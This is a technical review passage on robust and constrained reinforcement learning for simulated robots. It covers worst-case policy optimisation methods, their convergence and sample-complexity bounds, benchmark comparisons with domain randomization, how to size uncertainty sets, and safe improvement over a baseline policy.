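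For example, let γ = 0.99, L_r = 1, ε + δ = 0.01 and α = 0.5, with rewards between −1 and 1. The new penalty is 19,800. MRPO's penalty for the same change in dynamics would be 9,900 if the total variation distance were also 0.5. Returns can differ by at most 200, so neither bound is useful here. The new penalty is smaller than MRPO's only if (ε + δ)L_r is below 0.005.

The algorithm replaces the theoretical constants with two numbers that Lien and colleagues chose by experiment. As with MRPO, the theorem suggests what to balance but does not guarantee that the practical algorithm improves the worst case.

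### Does the mixture work better?

Lien and colleagues compared RAPPO with ordinary PPO and their own PPO version of SCPO on five MuJoCo tasks, using five training runs and 50 starting states per run. After every test step, they moved the robot towards nearby states with lower values. The table gives average returns without this attack and at the third of five attack strengths.

| Task | PPO, no attack | SCPO, no attack | RAPPO, no attack | PPO, attack | SCPO, attack | RAPPO, attack |
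|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 5286 | 6157 | 6146 | 1996 | 1795 | **3087** |
| Hopper | 3330 | 2644 | 3301 | 494 | 773 | **1244** |
| Walker2d | 3781 | 4313 | 4608 | 763 | 985 | **2160** |
| Ant | 6075 | 5915 | 6022 | 1016 | 831 | **1038** |
| Humanoid | 5357 | 5410 | 5355 | 1802 | 1783 | **2537** |

RAPPO had the highest return under attack on every task, though its lead on the ant was negligible. The returns varied widely. On Walker2d, for example, RAPPO's standard deviation was 1408.

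Without an attack, the SCPO version did clearly worse than PPO only on the hopper, where its return was 21% lower. It did better than PPO on the half-cheetah and walker. SCPO therefore does not generally cause the extreme caution seen in the grid world when it is used on these robots.

The attacks also differed between methods, because each attack used the tested policy's own value function to find bad states. A policy with an inaccurate value function may therefore face a weaker attack. Testing all the policies on the same set of displacements would have separated policy quality from attack strength.

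To test whether adjusting α mattered, Lien and colleagues also trained policies with α fixed at 0.5. At the same attack strength, these scored 2743 on the half-cheetah, 795 on the hopper and 1520 on the walker. The fixed mixture achieved most of RAPPO's improvement over SCPO on the half-cheetah, a little under half on the walker and almost none on the hopper, so adjusting α seems to matter more on some tasks than on others.

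Two further tests included physical changes. In the first, Lien and colleagues made the robot 20% larger and also attacked its state. On the half-cheetah, RAPPO scored 3124, PPO 1568 and SCPO 1083. On the humanoid, RAPPO scored 2644, PPO 891 and SCPO 1035. On the other three tasks, RAPPO's score was close to that of the better of the other two methods.

The second test compared RAPPO with MRPO when gravity and the robot's size were between 0.6 and 1.4 times their training values. RAPPO did better overall. MRPO's training had varied only mass and friction, by up to 20%, so the comparison also shows what can happen when the engineer varies the wrong parameters. The test did not include SCPO, so it gives no evidence that mixing ordinary and worst-case values improves on SCPO when only the physics changes.

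## Which methods provably reach the best worst-case policy, and how much data do they need?

For problems with finitely many states and actions, several methods provably converge to the policy with the highest worst-case return. Their proofs assume a rectangular uncertainty set and an accurate calculation of the worst dynamics. The guarantees are weaker when the policy must also respect a safety limit. How much data a method needs depends on the distance measure used to define the set. With total variation, robust learning can take fewer samples than ordinary learning, but with chi-square or KL sets it can take many times more.

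### Why gradient ascent is harder on the worst case

Robust value iteration finds the best worst-case policy in small problems, but most deep learning algorithms improve their policy by following a gradient. The gradient of the worst-case return is hard to follow because changing the policy can also change which dynamics are worst.

In the two-button example, the policy presses the left button with probability q, and the opponent puts the reward behind the button that the policy presses less often. With γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is therefore 4.74 times the smaller of q and 1 − q. Its slope is 4.74 below q = 0.5 and −4.74 above it, so the gradient does not exist at the best policy, q = 0.5. If each update moves q by 0.1, a policy that starts at 0.45 alternates between 0.45 and 0.55. Its worst-case return stays at 2.13, below the best possible value of 2.37, though smaller steps would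 bring it closer.

Li and colleagues show that, in one fixed environment, the gradient of the return with respect to the probability of action a in state s is d(s)Q(s,a)/(1 − γ), where d(s) is the share of time the policy spends in s, with later steps discounted. For the worst-case return, both d and Q should be computed under the dynamics that are worst for the current policy. Sun, He and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier methods in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* because those methods estimate worst-case values and then apply an ordinary policy update, which may not follow the true gradient.

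How much the state weights matter depends on the policy. A table can store separate action probabilities for each state, so raising the probability of actions with high worst-case values helps whatever weight each state gets. In a neural network, improving the policy in one state can worsen it in another, so the wrong weights can lower the worst-case return.

### Methods that converge

Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoid searching for the worst dynamics by choosing a simple uncertainty set. With probability R the opponent sends the agent to any state it likes, and otherwise the nominal model applies. The worst expected next value is then

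(1 − R) E[V(s')] + R V_min,

where the expectation is under the nominal model and V_min is the lowest value of any state. The algorithm can estimate this, and the gradient, from nominal experience. The drawback is the same as with total variation sets, because the opponent can send a robot from anywhere to the worst state there is.

*Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (Wang, Ho and Petrik, 2023) uses two nested loops. The inner loop holds the policy fixed and adjusts the transition probabilities by gradient descent until the return is close to its minimum. The outer loop then updates the policy against those dynamics.

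Li and colleagues propose robust policy mirror descent. Each round computes the current policy's action values under its worst dynamics, then shifts probability towards actions with higher values, with a penalty for moving far from the old policy. If the penalty is a KL divergence, the update is

π_new(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp(ηQ(s,a)),

where η is the step size. For two equally likely actions worth 5 and 4, a step size of 1 raises the probability of the better one to 73%, and a step size of 5 raises it to 99.3%.

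Li and colleagues prove that, if the step size grows from round to round, the policy comes within ε of the best worst-case value after a number of rounds proportional to log(1/ε), the same order as robust value iteration. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, an uncertainty set that is rectangular by state and action, and exact action values. The rate makes sense because a very large step picks the best action in each state, which turns the method into robust policy iteration. Each round of robust policy iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99, dividing the error by 100 takes at most 459 rounds.

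The proven convergence rate is slower with a constant step size than with growing steps. When the algorithm has to estimate the action values from experience in the nominal environment, the error falls quickly until it reaches the level of the noise. Reaching an error of ε requires on the order of 1/ε² transitions in total with growing steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, and 1/ε³ for one version with constant steps. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data with growing steps and eight times as much with that constant-step version.

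With exact values, these updates never lower the worst-case return, even though the worst-case dynamics change with the policy. Suppose that in every state, the new policy's actions have an average value at least as high as the old policy's. One robust backup with the new policy, applied to the old values, then leaves every state's value the same or higher. Further backups cannot lower the values, because raising the values of next states never lowers the minimum over dynamics. The backups converge to the new policy's worst-case values, which are therefore at least as high as the old ones. Each backup already takes the minimum over dynamics, so the argument does not need MRPO's assumption that successive worst environments are similar.

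### A property that no longer holds

The moving opponent causes more trouble in proofs about how quickly a policy approaches the best one. In an ordinary MDP, the best policy's actions are at least as good on average as the current policy's, when actions are scored by the current policy's action values and each state is weighted by how often the best policy visits it. Many convergence proofs can rely on this property, a form of monotonicity, because the weights stay the same in every round.

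The property can fail in a robust MDP. Suppose a robot can stop and collect a reward of 1, or continue. If it continues, the opponent sends it to state x or state y. In x, the right action earns 3 and the wrong one earns 0. In y, the robot always earns 2. For simplicity, this example ignores discounting.

The best policy continues and would choose the right action in x, so the opponent sends it to y, and it earns 2. The current policy stops and earns 1. It would choose the wrong action in x, so if it continued, the opponent would send the robot there and it would earn 0. Under the current policy's values, continuing therefore looks 1 worse than stopping. The gain from choosing the right action in x would offset this, but x gets no weight because the best policy never visits it under its own worst dynamics.

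Under the current policy's worst dynamics, the robot does reach x, where the right action gains 3, so the comparison again favours the best policy. The weights must therefore follow dynamics that change every round. Proofs can handle this by assuming that the agent has some probability of starting in every state, or by limiting how much the dynamics in the set differ from each other. Both approaches introduce constants that can be very large.

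### Updating a policy under a safety limit

Some tasks require maximizing a reward while respecting a limit. Sun and colleagues give the example of a drone on a search mission that must return and recharge before its battery runs out. They add a second score, called the utility, and require its discounted sum to stay above a threshold under the worst dynamics in the set. The dynamics that most reduce the reward may differ from those that most reduce the utility.

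Their method, Robust Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), repeats four steps:

1. Find the dynamics that give the current policy its lowest reward, using the inner loop of Wang, Ho and Petrik.
2. Look for a policy that earns more in those dynamics, with a limit δ on the average KL divergence from the current policy.
3. Find the dynamics that give the current policy its lowest utility.
4. Move to the closest policy that meets the utility threshold in those dynamics, according to a local estimate.

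Separating the improvement from the safety correction helps when the current policy already breaks the limit, because a single small update might not be able to do both.

Sun and colleagues first prove a robust version of the trust-region bound. The current policy does at least as well in the new policy's worst dynamics as in its own worst dynamics. The new policy therefore improves on the current policy's worst case if it beats the current policy in the new policy's worst dynamics. But those dynamics can't be determined until the new policy is chosen, so the algorithm uses the current policy's worst dynamics instead.

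This substitution weakens the result. When the current policy meets the threshold, their theorem gives

new worst-case return − old worst-case return ≥ −[M/(1−γ)] × [2L + 2γA_max/(1−γ)] × √(δ/2),

with L = √|A|/(1−γ)², where |A| is the number of actions. M is the largest ratio between how often the current policy visits a state under two different dynamics in the set, and A_max is the new policy's largest average advantage in any state. The right-hand side is never positive. Sun and colleagues call this a guarantee on reward improvement, but it limits how far the worst-case return can fall and does not promise that it will rise.

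The limit is also very loose. With γ = 0.99, four actions, δ = 0.001 and M at its minimum of 1, the limit on the fall is more than 89,000, although the return cannot exceed 100 when rewards are between 0 and 1. Lowering the limit to 1 would require a δ of about 10⁻¹³.

The bound on the utility has the same form, with 3L in place of 2L and an extra term for errors in finding the worst dynamics. If the current policy breaks the limit, both bounds become looser as the violation grows. The theorem covers continuous states if the algorithm finds nearly the worst dynamics. Sun and colleagues argue that a large enough neural network can represent these dynamics, but training might not find the right weights. L grows with the number of actions, so the bounds give no guarantee for continuous motor commands.

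The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Sun and colleagues compared RCPO with a constrained method that ignores model mismatch and with robust value iteration, which ignores the constraint. They ran each method five times on three small problems. On a gambling problem, RCPO met the constraint throughout training and earned nearly as much reward as robust value iteration, while the other two methods violated the constraint. On a slippery grid, only RCPO met it. On the third problem, all three methods met it, so the constraint made little difference.

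### When a penalty cannot find the best policy

A common way to handle a safety limit is to add the safety score, multiplied by a weight λ, to the reward and adjust λ until the policy meets the limit. In ordinary constrained MDPs, strong duality justifies this under standard conditions, since it means that the best value under the penalty, with λ chosen well, equals the best value under the limit. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two values can differ when the dynamics are uncertain.

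The paper's example has two states, which can be pictured as a robot's base and a remote site. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each step at the base and an inspection score of 1 for each step at the site. At the base, it can stay or try to go to the site. An attempt succeeds with a probability somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and the robot always returns to the base after one step at the site. The discount factor is 0.5.

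The reward is worst when attempts succeed 75% of the time, because the robot is then away more often. The inspection score is worst when they succeed 25% of the time.

| Policy at the base | Worst-case reward | Worst-case inspection score |
|---|---|---|
| Never go | 2.000 | 0 |
| Try to go half the time | 1.684 | 0.118 |
| Always try to go | 1.455 | 0.222 |

Suppose the inspection score must be at least 2/17, or about 0.118. The best policy then tries to go half the time and earns 1.684. No value of λ makes this policy the best under the penalty, because never going gives the highest total below λ = 2.45 and always going gives the highest total above it. At λ = 2.45 those two policies tie, and going half the time is worse than both. The penalty method's best value is 1.711, which is 0.027 more than the best policy earns.

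If the success probability were known, the reward and the inspection score would always add up to 2, so the policies would lie on a straight line and the gap would be zero. With uncertain dynamics, the opponent uses a different success probability for each score, so the policies no longer lie on a straight line.

Ma and colleagues set the threshold in this example at 1, but no policy can guarantee an inspection score above 0.222, so their reported gap of 21/22 is not a true duality gap. Lowering the threshold to 2/17 repairs the example and confirms their general claim.

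Choosing randomly between policies before the run can close the gap. If the robot has a 53% chance of committing to always go, and otherwise commits to never go, it meets the threshold on average and earns 1.711. Ma and colleagues note that Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues (2024) restored strong duality by allowing such random choices between deterministic policies. This may be unacceptable when every run has to be safe. Ma and colleagues also point out that methods that adjust λ could still converge despite a gap, although the usual proof no longer applies.

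### Raising the worst score directly

Ma and colleagues' alternative, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), does not use λ. It keeps a target for the reward and estimates all the worst-case scores in each round. If a safety score is too low, the next update raises that score. If the reward is too far below its target, the update raises the reward. If neither is the case, the algorithm records the policy and resets the target to that policy's reward.

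Taken literally, the last case leaves the policy unchanged, so the same case applies again in the next round and progress stops. CRPO, the earlier algorithm that RRPO adapts, improves the reward whenever the policy is safe, and RRPO presumably needs to do the same.

After T rounds, the worst-case reward is within order 1/√T + c of the best safe policy's, and any violation of a safety limit is of the same order. Here c is the largest total variation distance between any two next-state distributions that the set allows for the same state and action, and more training does not reduce it. Reducing the rest of the error to ε takes about 1/ε² rounds. For one common type of set, each round needs about 1/ε² samples, so the total is of order 1/ε⁴, and halving this part of the error takes about 16 times as much data.

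The remainder comes from the weights in the stopping robot example. The proof uses the states the best policy visits under its own worst dynamics, then adds an error term because the current policy's worst dynamics may differ. This error is at most 2/(1−γ)² times the total variation distance between the two distributions of visited states. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.01, that distance can reach about 0.5, so the error can be up to about 9,950. The theorem is informative only for very small sets of dynamics or short horizons.

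The method of Kitamura and colleagues (2025) leaves no such remainder, but according to Ma and colleagues, it needs about 1/ε⁴ rounds and an additional search for the right reward level.

Ma and colleagues tested RRPO on a small grid with a short path past dangerous squares and a longer, safer path. The agent did not slip during training but could slip during the test. RRPO learned the safer path, while CRPO, which ignores model uncertainty, learned the shorter one.

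### How many samples does robustness cost?

In robust learning, the data come from the nominal environment, and the opponent's dynamics exist only in the calculation. The learner can get these data by querying a generative model for any state and action, using a fixed offline dataset, or acting online in the nominal environment, where it sees only the states it reaches.

The most precise results assume a generative model. With |S| states and |A| actions, ordinary learning needs a number of samples of order

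|S||A| / [(1−γ)³ε²]

to find a policy within ε of the best. Constants and logarithms aside, that is ten billion samples for 1,000 states, ten actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proves new bounds for KL sets and compares them with earlier ones, including those of Shi and colleagues (2023) for total variation and chi-square sets. The table applies these bounds to γ = 0.99 and a radius of 0.1, again without constants and logarithms. Each range runs from the number of samples every method must use to the number known to be enough.

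| Uncertainty set | Samples compared with ordinary learning |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 times |
| Chi-square | 11 to 33 times |
| KL, smallest positive probability 0.01 | 11 to 64 times |

The rows do not describe equally large disturbances, because a radius of 0.1 means something different for each measure.

Total variation makes learning easier because it effectively shortens the horizon, as in the earlier example of a deterministic simulator. The learner can therefore estimate distant rewards less precisely, but the resulting policy is optimized for a more pessimistic objective.

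The chi-square distance is Σ [p(s') − p₀(s')]²/p₀(s'). Dividing by the nominal probability p₀ limits how much the opponent can change the probability of a rare outcome, but the opponent can still multiply it many times over. Suppose a robot falls with a probability of 0.001. With a chi-square radius of 1, the opponent can raise this to about 0.033. If the learner wrongly estimates the probability as 0.0005, it calculates a worst-case probability of only 0.023, so an error of 0.0005 in the estimate becomes an error of about 0.01 in the result. With total variation, the opponent adds the same amount to either estimate, so the error does not grow.

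KL sets have a similar problem with rare outcomes, and early bounds for them were enormous, some containing a factor of e^{1/(1−γ)}, which is about 10⁴³ when γ = 0.99. In the example from the table, the best earlier bound that Wang and colleagues list requires 10,000 times as many samples as ordinary learning, while theirs requires 64 times as many. When the radius is below both (1−γ)² and the smallest positive transition probability, their bound is of the same order as the one for ordinary learning.

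### When only the worst successor counts

A large KL radius makes the learning problem simpler again. The opponent needs a KL radius of ln(1/p) to make an outcome with nominal probability p certain to occur, which is about 2.30 for p = 0.1. In the earlier example with next states worth 10 and 0, a radius of 0.0444 lowered the expected next value from 9 to 8, and a radius of about 2.30 lowers it to 0.

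Let p now be the smallest positive transition probability anywhere in the nominal model. Once the radius reaches ln(1/p), the opponent can choose any possible next state with certainty, and the robust backup becomes

V(s) = max_a [r(s,a) + γ min V(s')],

where the minimum is over all next states that the nominal model allows. The probabilities no longer matter. Wang and colleagues call this a worst-path problem and show that it takes about |S||A|/p samples, apart from logarithms. The number does not depend on ε or γ, because the learner only has to see each possible next state once.

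If a single action has a rare outcome with probability 0.1, taking 44 samples gives a 99% chance of seeing it. If each of 10,000 state-action pairs has one such outcome, taking 132 samples per pair gives a 99% chance of seeing all of them. That is about 1.3 million samples in total, compared with ten billion in the earlier calculation.

The resulting policy treats a one-in-ten slip as certain at every step. Some transitions reach this limit at a smaller radius than others. For one with two equally likely outcomes, a radius of ln 2, or about 0.69, is enough.

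### Learning without a generative model

An online learner may also need values for states that it almost never visits in training. For example, a robot that never falls down the stairs in its training building learns nothing about what to do at the bottom, but the worst-case dynamics may often send it there. A learner with a generative model avoids this problem because it can sample transitions from any state, including the bottom of the stairs.

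He and colleagues (2025) limit how much more weight the worst dynamics can give to an outcome than the nominal dynamics do. Ma and colleagues report that the average shortfall per episode of their online algorithm, ORBIT, tends to zero as the number of episodes grows. Their upper and lower bounds on the number of samples match. The result applies to tasks of fixed length and a family of uncertainty sets that includes KL and chi-square sets.

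### Continuous states and actions

With continuous states, the learner almost never sees the same state twice, which makes the worst case hard to estimate. Given a single observed next state, the KL formula returns that state's value, because there are no other outcomes to give more weight to. In the example with values of 10 and 0, averaging these results over many observations gives the ordinary expected value of 9 instead of the worst-case value of 8. Collecting more single observations would not remove the error.

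Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, therefore learn a model that can produce many possible next states for the same state and action. Their method covers Wasserstein, total variation, KL and chi-square sets:

1. Train a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into samples, to generate next states from a fixed dataset of transitions. This happens only once.
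2. Run the current policy in the nominal environment to collect the states and actions at which to evaluate it.
3. At each of these points, generate next states with the model, compute the worst-case value with the dual formula, and train the critic on the results.
4. Sample actions from the current policy, give those with higher critic values exponentially greater weight, and train a second diffusion model on them as the new policy.

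A small amount of random exploration and added noise keeps the policy smooth enough for the proofs.

Huang and colleagues bound how far the final policy's worst-case return can fall below the best possible one. The bound has separate terms for errors in the critic and the learned transition model, and for the effect of the added exploration. It applies to the policy the algorithm runs, including the error from sampling actions with a trained network. The bound therefore goes further than the proof for R-MPO, which covers an exact backup.

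The conditions are still demanding, since the data must cover the relevant states and actions, the functions that the networks learn must be smooth, and the reward function must be known. The main analysis also assumes independent transitions, but consecutive steps of a run depend on each other. The learner therefore starts a new run for every transition and keeps only one step of it, so 10,000 transitions take 10,000 runs in each round of training. For Wasserstein sets, the dual formula also requires a search through the whole state space for every generated next state, which SCPO replaces with a gradient. The paper is purely theoretical and does not test the method.

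## How do the methods compare in tests, and what does robustness cost?

Researchers who propose a method usually run the tests that compare it with other methods, and they choose the tasks, the size of the changes in dynamics and the settings. Independent comparisons are rarer and more favourable to plain domain randomization. In the most detailed one, domain randomization had the highest average return on every task. A method designed for the worst case clearly beat it in the worst environment on only one task.

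### Five methods on five simulated robots

In *RRLS*, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) compared five methods, none of which they had invented: ordinary TD3, domain randomization, M2TD3, RARL and shifted-action training. All five used TD3 as the base algorithm and trained for five million steps, with ten training runs each.

The half-cheetah, hopper and walker tasks varied friction and two body masses. The ant task and the humanoid stand-up task varied three body masses. The tests covered an evenly spaced grid of these values, and the table gives the average return over the grid and the return in its worst environment. The highest value in each row is in bold.

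| Task | Measure | TD3 | Domain randomization | M2TD3 | RARL | Shifted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Average | 2600 | **7501** | 5577 | 4651 | 4198 |
| | Worst | −124 | 20 | **2323** | 960 | −745 |
| Half-cheetah | Average | 2351 | **6170** | 4001 | 207 | 1389 |
| | Worst | −546 | **2211** | 2032 | −212 | −819 |
| Hopper | Average | 733 | **1688** | 1193 | 276 | 340 |
| | Worst | 69 | 245 | **274** | 170 | 6 |
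| Humanoid | Average | 100,533 | **110,940** | 109,598 | 104,765 | 92,972 |
| | Worst | 64,577 | 64,887 | **71,901** | 67,822 | 48,318 |
| Walker | Average | 2965 | **4611** | 4311 | 2493 | 1501 |
| | Worst | 114 | 1318 | **2214** | 360 | 16 |

M2TD3's average return was 26% lower than domain randomization's on the ant, 29% lower on the hopper and 35% lower on the half-cheetah. These gaps are large compared with the variation between training runs. M2TD3's average was only 7% lower on the walker and 1% lower on the humanoid.

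The benefits of robust training are less certain than its drawbacks. M2TD3 did far better than domain randomization in the ant's worst environment. Its worst-case return on the walker was 68% higher, but the difference is less than two standard errors (the standard error estimates how far chance could shift the result). On the other three tasks, the runs varied too much to show which method had the better worst-case return. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that the half-cheetah is so well balanced that it gains little from worst-case training.

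Unmodified TD3 sometimes outperformed methods designed for robustness. Its worst-case return was higher than that of shifted-action training on all five tasks, and its average return was higher than RARL's on three.

Robust training can also be slower. On the walker, TD3 and domain randomization improved quickly at first, while RARL levelled off only towards the end of the five million steps. The simpler methods could therefore have looked better in a shorter experiment.

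Some of the parameter ranges are unusual. The ant's front left leg could weigh up to 75 times its normal mass. The hopper's torso mass was tested from 0.1 to 3.0, which excludes its normal value of 3.53. A high score under the worst conditions in such a range may matter little for a robot that will never face them.

Results can also differ between closely related studies. On a scale where TD3's worst-case return is 0 and M2TD3's is 1, RARL scored 0.44 on the ant in a test that varied three masses. It scored −1.32 in the IWOCS experiments, where Zouitine and colleagues varied two of those masses over the same ranges.

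### Larger benchmarks

Robust-Gymnasium, a benchmark by Gu and colleagues, has more than 60 tasks, but its published experiments include only four tests in which the environment changes. One test varied gravity and wind for a simulated ant, and another varied the lengths of a simulated hopper's torso and foot. In both, a robust method called OMPO performed well below its level in an unchanged environment.

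In the other two tests, a robot arm opened a door or lifted an object while details of the scene changed. RSC gave steadier results than two other robust methods, ATLA and DBC. RSC and the benchmark share two authors, so this comparison is not fully independent. None of the four tests included domain randomization or an ordinary algorithm, and each method had only three training runs.

Chen and colleagues grouped their test settings into four levels of increasing change. As a group, the robust methods scored higher than the ordinary ones at every level, although both groups did worse as the changes grew. When the dynamics changed, the best online methods were those that had varied the simulator during training, as domain randomization does, which fits the RRLS averages. Performance also depended partly on the base algorithm, so a robust method built on a strong algorithm may look better than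 it is.

Neither the RRLS experiments nor those of Gu and colleagues tested MRPO or SCPO. The 2024 survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes both benchmarks as new and not yet widely used.

### How the test affects the result

RRLS reports the score in the single worst environment, while Jiang and colleagues averaged scores over the worst 10% of environments in their MRPO experiments. The two measures can rank policies differently. Suppose a grid contains 1,000 environments. One policy earns 0 in one corner and 1,000 everywhere else, and another earns 500 everywhere. The second policy scores higher in the worst environment (500 against 0), but the first scores higher on average over the worst 100 (990 against 500).

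The single worst result is also more sensitive to noise. If all 1,000 environments have a true return of 1000 and the measurements have a standard deviation of 100, the lowest measurement will be about 676 on average, while the average of the lowest 100 will be about 825. A finer grid lowers the apparent worst case further, even if the policy is equally good everywhere.

Tests with fixed changes and tests with an active opponent can also give conflicting results. Zouitine and colleagues ran the RARL and shifted-action policies against the opponents they had trained with, which could act at every step. On the half-cheetah, the shifted-action policy scored 10,990 against its opponent but −819 in the worst fixed environment. A policy's score against a familiar opponent is therefore a poor predictor of how it will perform with a different mass or friction.

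Results also depend on whether the policy was trained on the changes used in the test. In RRLS, domain randomization and M2TD3 trained on exactly the ranges used in the test, while TD3 trained in one simulator and shifted-action training disturbed only the motor commands. The comparison therefore shows what an engineer can gain by knowing the right parameters and ranges. In the four tests by Gu and colleagues, the disturbances were also present during training, so those tests measure learning under disturbance more than transfer to new conditions.

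*AgentRobustBench* (2026) includes a test of language models that call software tools under conditions outside the training range. Randomised training never included temporary tool errors, but it closed about 27% of the performance gap they caused. The number of failed cases fell from 808 to 702. The retrained model was less likely to give up without making the required call, but it made slightly more wrong calls, about 460 instead of 430. This is encouraging evidence of transfer to an untrained disturbance, although tool errors have little in common with physical changes such as a change in a robot's weight.

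Some methods may appear robust only because they learned the task better. *DR-SAC* (2025), which presents a distributionally robust version of SAC, controlled for this on cartpole by training every method to an average score of 500 in the unchanged environment. The robust version then scored over 75% higher than SAC and DDPG at two levels of added noise. The paper tested its own method, but matching the starting scores makes the comparison more convincing.

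Tuning on the target environment can also distort a comparison. If an engineer tries ten settings and keeps the one that does best in the target, the result depends on information that would not be available in a new environment. Choosing among saved versions of a policy by their performance in the target has the same effect. Khor and Weng (2025) say in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* that people often try several high-scoring policies on the real robot and keep one that works.

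Three training runs are often too few to compare methods reliably. The difference between M2TD3 and domain randomization in the walker's worst environment was 896, with a standard error of about 490 over ten runs. With only three runs and the same variation between runs, the standard error would be about 890, about as large as the difference.

### How large should the uncertainty set be?

The uncertainty set needs to be large enough to include the real environment, but making it too large can make useful behaviour look too risky. Suppose a robot can run, walk or stand still, and the set contains every friction value from some minimum up to 1. Each policy's return is lowest at the minimum friction, so the table gives its return there for three possible minimums.

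| Lowest friction in the set | Run | Walk | Stand still | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 10 | Run |
| 0.4 | 0 | 60 | 10 | Walk |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Stand still |

If the real friction is 0.4, the smallest set gives a return of 0, the middle set 60, and the largest 10.

Most deep learning experiments set the size of the uncertainty set by hand. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) points out that choosing a set in advance assumes some knowledge of the kind or size of the coming change. Testing several sizes and keeping the best provides that knowledge only if the tests resemble the real environment.

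*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared policies trained without randomization to policies trained with four increasingly wide randomization ranges. Wider ranges covered more environments but made learning harder and gave policies less practice in each part of the range. The best width depended on both the task and the algorithm, so a width tuned on one robot may not suit another.

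Data from the target environment can replace some of the guesswork. EPOpt, for example, uses runs there to narrow its distribution of simulators. For problems with finitely many states, statistics can also provide a set that contains the true dynamics with a chosen probability. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016) do this in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*. If the data contain N samples of each state and action, their radius is

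e = √[ (2/N) ln( |S||A| 2^|S| / δ ) ],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities is at most e for every state and action. The total variation distance is half this sum.

With ten states, ten actions, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the total variation radius is about 0.085. With 1,000 states, it grows to 0.59, so the opponent could redirect more than half the probability after any action. Bringing the radius back to 0.085 would take about 49,000 samples for each of the 10,000 combinations of state and action.

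Knowing part of the physics reduces how much must be learned from data. In one experiment, an agent buys and sells energy using a battery. Because the battery's behaviour is well understood, the agent only has to learn how the price moves between ten levels, rather than the dynamics of all 1,000 combinations of state and action.

A confidence set of this kind covers errors due to limited data, but not changes in the environment after data collection.

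### Improving on a policy already in use

A hospital or company often has a policy that works acceptably and mainly wants to avoid replacing it with a worse one. The policy with the best worst-case performance may still do worse than the existing one, because it may give up performance under the real dynamics to protect against dynamics that never occur.

Petrik and colleagues therefore compare the new policy π with the existing one, the baseline π_B, under the same dynamics P:

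max_π min_{P∈𝒫} [ J(π,P) − J(π_B,P) ].

J(π,P) is the expected return of policy π under dynamics P. Keeping the baseline policy gives a difference in return of 0 under every P in the set, so the best policy's smallest difference from the baseline is at least 0. The new policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline if the true dynamics are in the set.

An older test accepts a new policy only if its worst return is higher than the baseline's best return, so it can reject obvious improvements. Suppose the new policy earns 1 on the first step and the baseline earns 0, and both then reach the same state, whose uncertain value is between −10 and 10. The new policy's worst return is −9 and the baseline's best is 10, so the test rejects the new policy. But the new policy is always better by exactly 1, because the uncertain value affects both policies equally.

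The best policy may have to choose actions at random. Suppose there are two possible environments and two new actions. One action gains 1 over the baseline in the first environment and nothing in the second, and the other does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees any gain, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected gain of 0.5.

Finding the best policy under this objective is NP-hard, even when the uncertainty set is rectangular, because the opponent's choice affects two returns at once. The practical algorithm assumes that the transitions after the baseline's actions are known exactly. The baseline's return is then fixed, so the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP. The assumption is reasonable if the baseline produced most of the data, but the guarantee no longer covers errors in those transitions.

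Petrik and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid that represents customers using a website. With few samples, it improved on the baseline much more than the other methods did, because it kept the baseline's actions wherever the model was uncertain. Treating the learned model as exact could produce a policy much worse than the baseline. In the battery task, the algorithm performed best in most cases, averaged over five runs. A robust MDP without the baseline did about as well as treating the model as exact.

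### Adapting instead of preparing

Another approach is to work out the dynamics during use and change behaviour accordingly, as a policy with memory can do within a run.

Adaptation takes time, so it helps more the longer the dynamics stay the same. Suppose a robust policy always earns a reward of 0.8 per step, while an adaptive one earns nothing for its first 50 steps under new dynamics and 1 per step after that. If friction is unknown but constant over 1,000 steps, the adaptive policy earns 950 and the robust one 800. If friction changes every 100 steps, the adaptive policy earns only 500. The two earn the same when friction changes every 250 steps.

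This calculation assumes that the robot survives the first 50 steps. If a wrong guess makes it fall, it may never use what it has learned, so a policy prepared in advance is safer.

M2TD3's result on the ant is an example of what preparation can achieve without adaptation. Its policy received only the current state, not how the body had responded earlier, yet its score averaged 2323 in the worst environment. Among adaptive methods, Peng and colleagues' recurrent policy did better on a real robot arm than their policy without memory, although in few trials.

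A policy can also adapt by continuing to train, which needs more experience. *Effective Reinforcement Learning Control using Conservative Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) tests this with CSAC. After 300,000 training steps on the simulated half-cheetah, friction suddenly rose to 1.5, 2 or 2.5 times its original value, and training continued. CSAC recovered faster than SAC at all three levels. At 2.5 times the original friction, SAC became very unstable and did not return to its earlier performance. CSAC's developers ran this test themselves. They ran it in simulation, and a real robot could break before its policy recovers.

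These experiments used different tasks and measured different things, so they do not show which approach is better. The two approaches can also be combined by training a policy with memory to do well in the worst environments.

### Tests on physical robots

Few tests on physical robots compare a robust method directly with domain randomization. The closest is a test by Mehta and colleagues on a small robot arm, but their method does not optimise worst-case performance. Zhai and colleagues flew a quadcopter using a robust method, but compared it with a conventional controller.

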